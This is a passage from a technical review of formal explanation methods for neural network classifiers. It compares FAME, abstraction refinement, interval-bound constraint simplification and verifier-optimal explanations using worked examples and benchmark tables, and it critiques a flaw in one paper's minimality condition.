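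A worse traversal order is a more plausible explanation for the gap. Wu, Li and colleagues computed the order with one software package for fully connected networks and another for convolutional ones, because the first gave tighter interval bounds and smaller explanations. When they ran an earlier form of QuickXplain in plain pixel order, they got 265.3 features on MNIST-FC and 158.2 on MNIST-CNN, close to the FAME paper's figures. The same order gave 461.2 and 464.7 on the GTSRB networks, far more than the FAME paper reports. Traversal order could therefore explain the gap only if the order used for the FAME paper's figures was bad for digits but good for traffic signs.

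The limits on brightness fit the pattern better. Wu, Li and colleagues say in a footnote that they clip the permitted range to the inputs' limits when those are known. The footnote is about the traversal order, but the exact checks may well do the same. Boumazouza and colleagues describe an MNIST pixel as varying by 0.05 in both directions and do not mention clipping.

Most pixels in an MNIST image are black (brightness 0), so they can only become lighter if the range is cut off at 0. Without the cut, a black pixel can also fall to −0.05, which doubles its range and adds values that no image can have. A pixel that is harmless when it gets lighter may be harmful when it gets darker, so the explanation has to fix more pixels. The cut should make little difference in colour photographs of traffic signs, where few values are so close to the limits. Neither paper confirms this reasoning.

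If it is correct, the comparison within FAME's table is still fair as long as both methods used the same range. But the MNIST sizes in the two papers would be for different problems, so FAME's final average of 224.41 features on MNIST-FC could not be compared with the 179.5 in the VeriX+ paper.

### Explaining a smaller network first

FAME simplifies the network by bounding each ReLU with straight lines. *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, which Bassan, Elboher and colleagues presented at ICML in 2025, instead shrinks the network by merging units that behave alike on the permitted inputs. For example, it can merge sigmoid units, whose smooth activation function rises from 0 to 1, if their outputs all stay close to 1. It then tests features on the smaller network and restores units only when a test fails.

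Merging works much as in the shortened proofs for Marabou, with intervals in place of the deleted units' outputs. If B is the set of units deleted from a layer, and the next layer has weight matrix W and constant vector b, the program replaces b with

b + W_B I_B,

where W_B holds the weights on the deleted units and I_B holds their intervals. The abstract network therefore returns a range for each score instead of a single number. A set of features is sufficient for it if the predicted class's lowest score is above every rival's highest score on all permitted inputs.

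Such a set is also sufficient for the original network. Given any permitted input, both networks start with the same values. At each later layer, the original network adds the actual outputs of the deleted units, while the abstract network adds intervals that contain those outputs, so the abstract network's possible values always include the original network's values. The original network's final scores therefore lie within the computed ranges. If the predicted class scores highest for all values in those ranges, it also scores highest in the original network.

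The intervals depend on which features are free, so the program builds a new abstract network for every query. It goes through the features in traversal order and does the following for each one:

1. Build an abstract network for the query that frees this feature along with those already free.
2. If the verifier proves the query, free the feature.
3. Otherwise, take the abstract network's counterexample and run the original network on it. If the decision changes, fix the feature.
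4. If the decision doesn't change, restore some of the merged units and repeat from step 2.

The coarsest network keeps 10% of the units, and each refinement restores another 10% until the original network is back. For the next feature, the program starts at the level where the last proof succeeded, because the queries only get harder as more features become free.

In the two-input network, let ε = 0.5 and suppose the program tests x₁ first. With x₂ fixed at 0, both ReLUs output exactly 0, so the program can delete them without any loss. The remaining margin, 0.4 + 0.5·x₁, is at least 0.15, so x₁ becomes free. With x₂ free as well, each ReLU's output lies in [0, 0.5]. If the program deletes both ReLUs, the lowest margin is −0.85, at x₁ = x₂ = −0.5. The original network's margin there is 0.15, so the counterexample is false. Restoring the first ReLU raises the minimum to −0.35, but the counterexample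 is still false. An exact verifier finds the true minimum of 0.15 and frees x₂ only when both ReLUs are restored. The resulting explanation is empty, whereas stopping at the coarsest level would have left {x₂}.

If the verifier is complete, the final explanation is exactly minimal and matches the one the deletion loop finds using the same feature order. The smaller networks never lead to a wrong answer, because a proof on a smaller network also holds for the original, and the program tests every counterexample on the original. Any query not settled this way eventually reaches the original network, so each feature gets the same answer as in the ordinary loop.

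The experiments don't quite meet this condition. They use CORA, a verifier that encloses a network's outputs instead of computing them exactly. Two of the three main networks also use sigmoid units, which a verifier can't split into two linear cases. The explanations are sufficient, but they may be minimal only relative to CORA.

### How much abstraction refinement saves

Bassan and colleagues compared their method with the deletion loop on the original network, using CORA for both and treating each pixel as one feature. The MNIST network is fully connected, with layers of 200 sigmoid units. The CIFAR-10 and GTSRB networks are convolutional, the first with ReLUs and the second with sigmoid units. The radius was 0.01 for MNIST and GTSRB but 0.001 for CIFAR-10, because that network was not very robust.

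| Dataset | Time, original network | Time, abstraction refinement | Time limit for sizes | Size at the limit, original network | Size at the limit, abstraction refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 207.80 s | 121.95 s | 100 s | 408.7 | 204.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,838.2 s | 1,180.5 s | 1,000 s | 448.7 | 308.2 |
| GTSRB | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 10,000 s | 502.4 | 230.6 |

The method cut the time by 41% on MNIST, 36% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on GTSRB, where an explanation still took almost three hours. The explanation sizes also measure speed, because every feature the program hasn't reached when time runs out stays in the explanation. The faster method therefore returns a shorter one. Given enough time and a complete verifier, both methods would return the same set of features.

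Runs at a fixed level of detail show why refinement helps. On MNIST, explanations averaged 507.3 pixels when the network was reduced to 10% of its units, 285.5 at 50%, and 372.7 at 90%. The 10% network takes an average of 0.08 seconds per query, or about 63 seconds for 784 pixels, so it could normally finish within the time limit. Its explanations were long because it had lost too much detail. The 90% network was more precise but too slow to reach all the pixels. The full method did better than any fixed level because it freed the easy pixels quickly with small networks and used larger networks only for the hard ones.

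This also suggests that a coarse relaxation can leave a much larger gap than CROWN left on FAME's networks. On MNIST, explanations from the 10% network had about 300 more pixels than those from the full method. That difference is far larger than the 0.73 or 8.56 features that Marabou removed after FAME, though it isn't exactly a minimality gap because the two sets of explanations come from separate runs.

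Refinement takes time too. On GTSRB, an average query took 1.89 seconds with 10% of the units and 15.68 seconds with 90%. A feature that went through all nine levels would need about 80 seconds, five times as long as one query at the last level. The method saves time only because it decides most features using coarse networks and doesn't return to the coarsest level for each new feature.

The savings seem to be smaller for ReLU networks. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 1,000 seconds, the method shortened the explanation by 31% for the ReLU network and by 46% for a sigmoid version. Saturated sigmoid units have very narrow output ranges, so merging them loses little. The savings don't grow steadily with network size. On three CIFAR-10 networks of increasing size, the method cut the running time by 29%, 25% and 29%, although the largest took four times as long as the smallest.

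The radius affects the size of the explanation more than any of these choices does. On MNIST, the average explanation grew from 59 pixels at a radius of 0.007 to 219 at 0.012.

The paper also makes a more striking but less reliable comparison. On the aircraft network TaxiNet, its method took 36 seconds, while the original VeriX paper reported 8,815 seconds. Much of the difference may come from the verifier, since VeriX used Marabou, which is exact. We also can't tell which method gave smaller explanations. Those from Bassan and colleagues averaged 699 pixels, but they say the VeriX paper gave no explanation size for this network.

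### Simplifying the exact constraints with interval bounds

*Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) uses intervals, the simplest relaxation, to help a mixed-integer solver. It starts from the original method of Ignatiev and colleagues, in which free features may take any value in their domain.

For each query, the program first computes intervals for all units. If the predicted class's lowest score is above every other class's highest score, the program frees the feature without calling the solver. Otherwise, it uses the intervals to simplify the solver's problem.

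In the mixed-integer encoding, each ReLU has a switch whose constraints depend on the lower and upper limits, l and u, of its input z. The program computes tight limits for the whole input domain before any explanation starts. During a query, most features may still be fixed, so even simple intervals can be narrower than the stored limits. The program therefore keeps the higher of the two lower limits and the lower of the two upper limits. If l is then positive, it replaces the constraints with a = z, where a is the ReLU's output. If u is zero or negative, it replaces them with a = 0. Either replacement removes the switch, so the solver has fewer cases to consider.

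In the two-input example at ε = 1, the query for x₁ keeps x₂ fixed at 0. The intervals give a lower bound of −0.1 on the margin, so they can't free x₁. But they show that both ReLUs always output 0, so neither needs a switch. The solver then only has to solve a linear program, and it quickly finds the counterexample at x₁ = −1.

This method returns the same explanation as the solver alone, because an interval proof succeeds only where the solver would also have proved the query, and the simplified constraints describe the same network on the permitted inputs. FAME, by contrast, uses relaxed bounds to free a whole set of features before the exact verifier starts, so it can reach a different explanation that is also exactly minimal.

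Gomes and colleagues tested 14 networks with 3 to 8 layers and 3 to 16 units per layer. The table shows the total time for 180 images from the Digits dataset, which has 64 features, and for 20 MNIST images.

| Network | Solver alone | Intervals first | Switches removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 3 layers of 8 | 186.55 s | 189.13 s | 52% |
| Digits, 4 layers of 16 | 1,510.58 s | 350.66 s | 68% |
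| Digits, 6 layers of 12 | 3,505.43 s | 375.80 s | 67% |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 8 | 1,455.59 s | 2,443.89 s | 61% |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 10 | 5,267.60 s | 2,899.72 s | 63% |
| MNIST, 6 layers of 8 | 9,170.63 s | 2,513.24 s | 59% |

The largest time saving was 89%, on the six-layer Digits network. On the six-layer MNIST network, the time per image fell from 459 to 126 seconds. The new method was slower on eight of the 14 networks, mostly because their queries were so easy that computing intervals and rewriting constraints took more time than it saved.

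The paper also reports that the solver's time on this network fell from 9,152 seconds to 0.13 seconds. The lower figure probably doesn't cover all the solver's work. Intervals can prove that a feature may be free but never that it must stay, so every feature in every explanation needs at least one call to the solver. Yet the reported solver time is about 3 milliseconds per input on the four smaller datasets and 6.5 on MNIST, whatever the size of the network, so it may include only one call per input. The total times don't have this problem and show a real improvement on the harder networks.

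On MNIST, the new method took between 0.16 and 0.18 seconds per feature on all three networks, although the solver alone needed six times as long on the hardest network as on the easiest. Most of the new method's time probably now goes to the fixed work of computing intervals and rebuilding the problem for each feature, which a faster implementation could reduce.

The experiments compare the method only with the original approach from 2018, not with VeriX+ or FaVeX. Marabou already tightens bounds within each query, so adding an interval step before it would probably save less than the 89% Gomes and colleagues measured.

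## Explanations that mark undecided features

On networks with 20 ReLUs, Marabou settled most of the queries that CROWN had left undecided. On much larger networks, many queries time out, and the finished explanation doesn't show which features the deletion loop kept because of a timeout. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban proposed verifier-optimal explanations, which do show this, at ECOOP 2026, a programming conference.

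### Three labels and three conditions

A verifier-optimal explanation divides the features into three sets:

- *Invariants* (R) are free. The verifier has proved that they can all vary together.
- *Counterfactuals* (C) are fixed because the verifier found a counterexample.
- *Unknowns* (U) are fixed because the verifier stayed undecided.

The explanation consists of the counterfactuals and the unknowns together. Let v(F) be the verifier's answer when the features in F are free: 1 for a proof, −1 for a counterexample and 0 for undecided. The definition sets three conditions:

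1. v(R) = 1, and v(R ∪ {j}) ≠ 1 for every j in C ∪ U.
2. v(R ∪ U) = 0.
3. v(R ∪ U ∪ {i}) = −1 for every i in C.

Condition 1 makes the explanation sufficient and minimal relative to v. The other two concern the labels, and in both of them the unknowns vary along with the invariants.

A complete verifier never returns 0, so there can be no unknowns. Condition 3 then requires a counterexample for each fixed feature when only that feature and the invariants vary, which is exact minimality. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban state this as a lemma. For the lemma to hold, the definition should apply condition 2 only when there are unknowns, because when U is empty, condition 2 becomes v(R) = 0 and contradicts condition 1.

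### Nine features, two runs

The paper illustrates the definition with a small classifier for a breast cancer dataset, which has nine input features, four ReLUs and two outputs. The radius is 0.6, and the verifier is a branch-and-bound search with CROWN bounds. Both runs below visit the features in order from 1 to 9.

| Feature | Free set in the standard run | Answer | Free set in the new run | Answer |
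|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | each feature with all earlier ones | proved | the same | proved |
| 6 | 1–6 | counterexample | 1–6 | counterexample |
| 7 | 1–5, 7 | undecided | 1–5, 7 | undecided |
| 8 | 1–5, 8 | proved | 1–5, 7, 8 | counterexample |
| 9 | 1–5, 8, 9 | undecided | 1–5, 7, 9 | counterexample |
| Explanation | {6, 7, 9} | | {6, 7, 8, 9} | |

The runs diverge at feature 7, which the standard run fixes and the new run labels unknown and lets vary. The verifier then finds counterexamples for features 8 and 9. The new explanation is one feature longer, but only feature 7 is marked as unknown. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban describe the counterfactuals 6, 8 and 9 as more important to the classification than feature 7.

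Four ReLUs have only 16 on/off combinations, so an exact verifier could easily decide all these queries. The undecided answers represent the timeouts that occur on larger networks.

### Why unknown features stay free

Counterexamples are easier to find when more features can vary. Suppose an image has 100 pixels, the margin is 0.98, and each free pixel can lower the margin by up to 0.05. The decision holds with any 19 pixels free but not with 20. Suppose also that the verifier finds every counterexample that exists but can't certify the decision with more than 10 pixels free, although a real verifier would bound such a simple margin exactly.

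The standard loop frees 10 pixels and then tests each of the other 90 together with those 10. Varying eleven pixels can lower the margin only to 0.43, so no counterexample exists, and all 90 queries end undecided. The new version also frees 10 pixels and leaves the next nine undecided, but it lets those nine keep varying. From the 20th pixel on, every query has a counterexample. The explanation is the same 90 pixels, now divided into 9 unknowns and 81 counterfactuals.

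In this example, the counterfactuals alone are an exactly minimal explanation. This is true whenever the decision actually holds with all the invariants and unknowns free, because the counterfactuals are then sufficient and, by condition 3, each has a counterexample that changes only that feature and free ones. A program could therefore use one more query to ask a stronger verifier whether R ∪ U is safe. A proof would remove all the unknowns from the explanation at once and make it exactly minimal. A counterexample would show that the counterfactuals alone are not sufficient.

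Without that proof, a counterfactual label doesn't necessarily show that the feature has to stay fixed, because the counterexample behind it may also change unknowns, which are part of the explanation. The 100 pixels in the example are interchangeable, and a pixel's label depends only on its place in the order.

In the paper's first version, from December 2025, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban wrote that the labels suggest strong sensitivity to counterfactual features and weaker sensitivity to unknowns. In the published version, they drop that sentence but still call the counterfactuals "clearly decisive".

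### The nine-feature example breaks condition 1

The new run ends with features 1 to 5 as invariants. Condition 1 requires that the verifier can't certify these five together with any feature in the explanation. But in the standard run, the same verifier certified features 1 to 5 and 8 together. Feature 8 could therefore be free, so {6, 7, 8, 9} is neither verifier-optimal by the paper's definition nor minimal relative to the verifier.

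The paper includes a theorem that its algorithm always returns a verifier-optimal explanation, on the grounds that the three conditions hold "by construction". But once the algorithm marks a feature as unknown, it tests each later feature with the unknown also free. It therefore never tests feature 8 with only the invariants free, which is the query in condition 1. The explanation it returns is still sufficient, because the verifier has certified the invariants.

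A different labelling of the standard explanation {6, 7, 9} satisfies all three conditions. Take features 1 to 5 and 8 as invariants, 9 as the only unknown, and 6 and 7 as counterfactuals:

- For condition 1, there are known counterexamples when feature 6 or 7 joins the invariants, and the verifier was undecided about feature 9.
- For condition 2, the standard run left the query on features 1 to 5, 8 and 9 undecided.
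- For condition 3, the same counterexamples for features 6 and 7 remain valid when feature 9 is also free. (The verifier has to find them again, or the program has to save them.)

The new run found the counterexample for feature 7 while testing feature 8. The counterexample must change feature 7, because changing only features 1 to 5 and 8 is safe. It therefore proves that feature 7 has to stay in the standard explanation, where feature 8 is free. The paper says that features 7 and 9 might both turn out to be removable, but only feature 9 can be removed. The new run ranks feature 7 as less important than feature 8, but the shorter explanation needs feature 7 and doesn't include feature 8.

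A program could restore condition 1 by retesting the fixed features with only the invariants free. It would then have to update the labels, since freeing feature 8 also changes the label of feature 7. This would bring back many of the undecided queries that make the standard method slow.

### No new invariants after the first unknown

A verifier is monotone if, whenever it certifies a set of free features, it also certifies every subset of that set. With a monotone verifier, the new version can't find any more invariants after its first unknown. Suppose the verifier is undecided when the invariants R and a feature u are free. Every later query frees R, u and at least one more feature. If the verifier certified one of these larger sets, it would also have certified R ∪ {u}, which it didn't. Every feature after u therefore becomes a counterfactual or another unknown.

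The standard loop doesn't have this limitation because it fixes u and returns to a smaller free set, which is how it freed feature 8.

CROWN isn't always monotone, and neither is a search with a time limit, though researchers often assume monotonicity. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025), for example, assumes a similar property for its approximate verifiers. Without monotonicity, the verifier may occasionally prove a query after an earlier one ended undecided. Such a proof covers all the unknowns as well as the new feature, so the program could turn them all into invariants, but the published algorithm frees only the new feature.

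The first version of the paper had a hypothetical example of this. The verifier is undecided about features 1, 2, 4 and 5 together, but later proves that 1, 2, 4, 5 and 8 can all vary. The run makes feature 8 an invariant and still reports 5 as unknown, although the proof shows that 5 can be free too.

With a monotone verifier, the first undecided feature determines the whole explanation. A program could stop there, fix all the remaining features, and return the same set, so the later queries only serve to label those remaining features.

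### Results on larger networks

De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban tested the definition on two convolutional networks. CNN-7 has seven layers and about 17 million parameters, and CNN-3 has three layers. For colour images, CNN-7 has about 230,000 ReLUs and CNN-3 about 24,600. Both were trained with methods that make networks easier to certify. The verifier was OVAL, a branch-and-bound program from the University of Oxford that searches for proofs with relaxed bounds and for counterexamples with adversarial attacks. Each query had a limit of 60 seconds.

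The results are averages over the first 10 test images for CNN-3 and only the first 3 for CNN-7. Sizes are in pixels, and both methods used the same traversal order for each dataset.

| Network, dataset and radius | Standard size | Standard time | New size | Counterfactuals | Unknowns | New time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-3, MNIST, 0.25 | 247.80 | 2,690 s | 254.70 | 160.30 | 94.40 | 613 s |
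| CNN-3, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 461.00 | 8,984 s | 462.10 | 210.40 | 251.70 | 1,151 s |
| CNN-7, MNIST, 0.25 | 452.00 | 14,318 s | 456.66 | 207.33 | 249.33 | 4,447 s |
| CNN-7, CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 730.67 | 25,487 s | 733.33 | 467.00 | 266.33 | 6,533 s |

The standard method found no counterexamples in any of the four settings. On CNN-7 and CIFAR-10, it took about seven hours per image and returned 731 pixels, all undecided. The new method took less than two hours and found counterexamples for 467 of its 733 pixels. Across the four settings, the new method was 3 to 8 times as fast because its queries end as soon as an attack succeeds.

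The new explanations are less than 3% longer, even though the new method can hardly free anything after its first unknown. This is because both methods visit the least influential pixels first, so few pixels that the verifier could free remain by the time a query fails. The two runs are identical up to that point. If the new method freed nothing afterwards, the difference in size equals the number of pixels the standard method freed after its first failure, which is between 1 and 7 per image on average. The standard method spent most of its time, up to several hours per image, on queries that freed almost nothing.

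The differences also suggest that the problem with condition 1 occurs beyond the nine-feature example. If the standard run frees a pixel after its first failure and the new run frees none, the new explanation includes a pixel that the verifier could have certified as free. This probably happened on some images in all four settings.

If every undecided query in the standard method had lasted the full 60 seconds, the 731 undecided pixels on CNN-7 and CIFAR-10 would have taken more than 12 hours instead of seven. On CNN-3 and MNIST, the average was only 11 seconds per undecided pixel. OVAL must have stopped early on many queries, and the paper doesn't explain why.

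FaVeX's speed techniques helped less on CNN-7 than on small networks. For verifier-optimal explanations, they cut the time of a one-by-one search from 7,980 to 4,447 seconds on MNIST, but only from 6,869 to 6,533 seconds on CIFAR-10. Reusing branches made almost no difference, probably because a split that helps with one query is unlikely to help with the next when there are so many ReLUs to choose from.

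### How much the labels depend on the program

For CNN-7 on CIFAR-10, a proof that the invariants and unknowns can all vary together would shorten the average explanation from 733 pixels to 467. But the MNIST results show that varying them together isn't always safe. With the same traversal order, the one-by-one search labelled 142 pixels as counterfactuals and 315 as unknowns, while FaVeX, which has a better attack, labelled 207 as counterfactuals and 249 as unknowns.

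The two runs may agree up to the first pixel that the one-by-one search labels unknown and FaVeX labels a counterfactual. If they do, FaVeX's counterexample for that pixel changes only pixels that the one-by-one search labels invariant or unknown. Changing those pixels together can then change the network's prediction, so the search's 142 counterfactuals alone are not a sufficient explanation. A better attack might show the same for FaVeX's 207 counterfactuals.

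The counterexamples also give little information about how many pixels an exact verifier could remove. If 467 of 733 pixels had proper witnesses, the verifier could remove at most the other 266. But every counterfactual came after the first unknown, because the standard run is identical up to that point and found no counterexamples. Each counterexample may therefore depend on changing that first unknown pixel, and judging by the labels alone, fixing it might rule out all 467. A program could find out more by returning the unknown pixels in each counterexample to their original values and running the network again. If the decision is still wrong, the counterexample is a proper witness.

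De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban point out that the division between counterfactuals and unknowns also depends on the traversal order. For CNN-3 on CIFAR-10, the order based on α-CROWN gave 210 counterfactuals in an explanation of 462 pixels, and the VeriX+ order gave 262 in one of 469. A larger number of counterfactuals is not a sign of a better explanation. For CNN-7 on CIFAR-10, the original VeriX order gave the most counterfactuals, 729, but also by far the longest explanation, at 945 of the image's 1,024 pixels.

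The limit on how many saved branches FaVeX may reuse also affected the number of counterfactuals, although it is meant to affect only speed. On CNN-7 and MNIST, raising the limit from 25 to 500 reduced the average number of counterfactuals from 207 to 186, while the explanation stayed almost the same size.

### Limits that the paper acknowledges

De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban write that explanations still take on the order of an hour per image, even on networks trained to be easy to verify, and that these networks are smaller than those in many real applications. Their experiments cover only ReLU networks, image data and a single verifier. They expect the main trends to hold for other verifiers but warn that text may require substantial changes to the method because words are discrete. Extending the method to other kinds of network will require better verifiers.

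They don't list the sample size as a limitation, although three images are too few to estimate an average reliably. They also show an MNIST image on which the counterfactual pixels suggest a recognizable change from one digit to another, whereas the standard explanation is too large to interpret. That image is the fifth in the test set, so it isn't one of the three used for the CNN-7 averages. They don't measure how often the counterfactuals form such a pattern.
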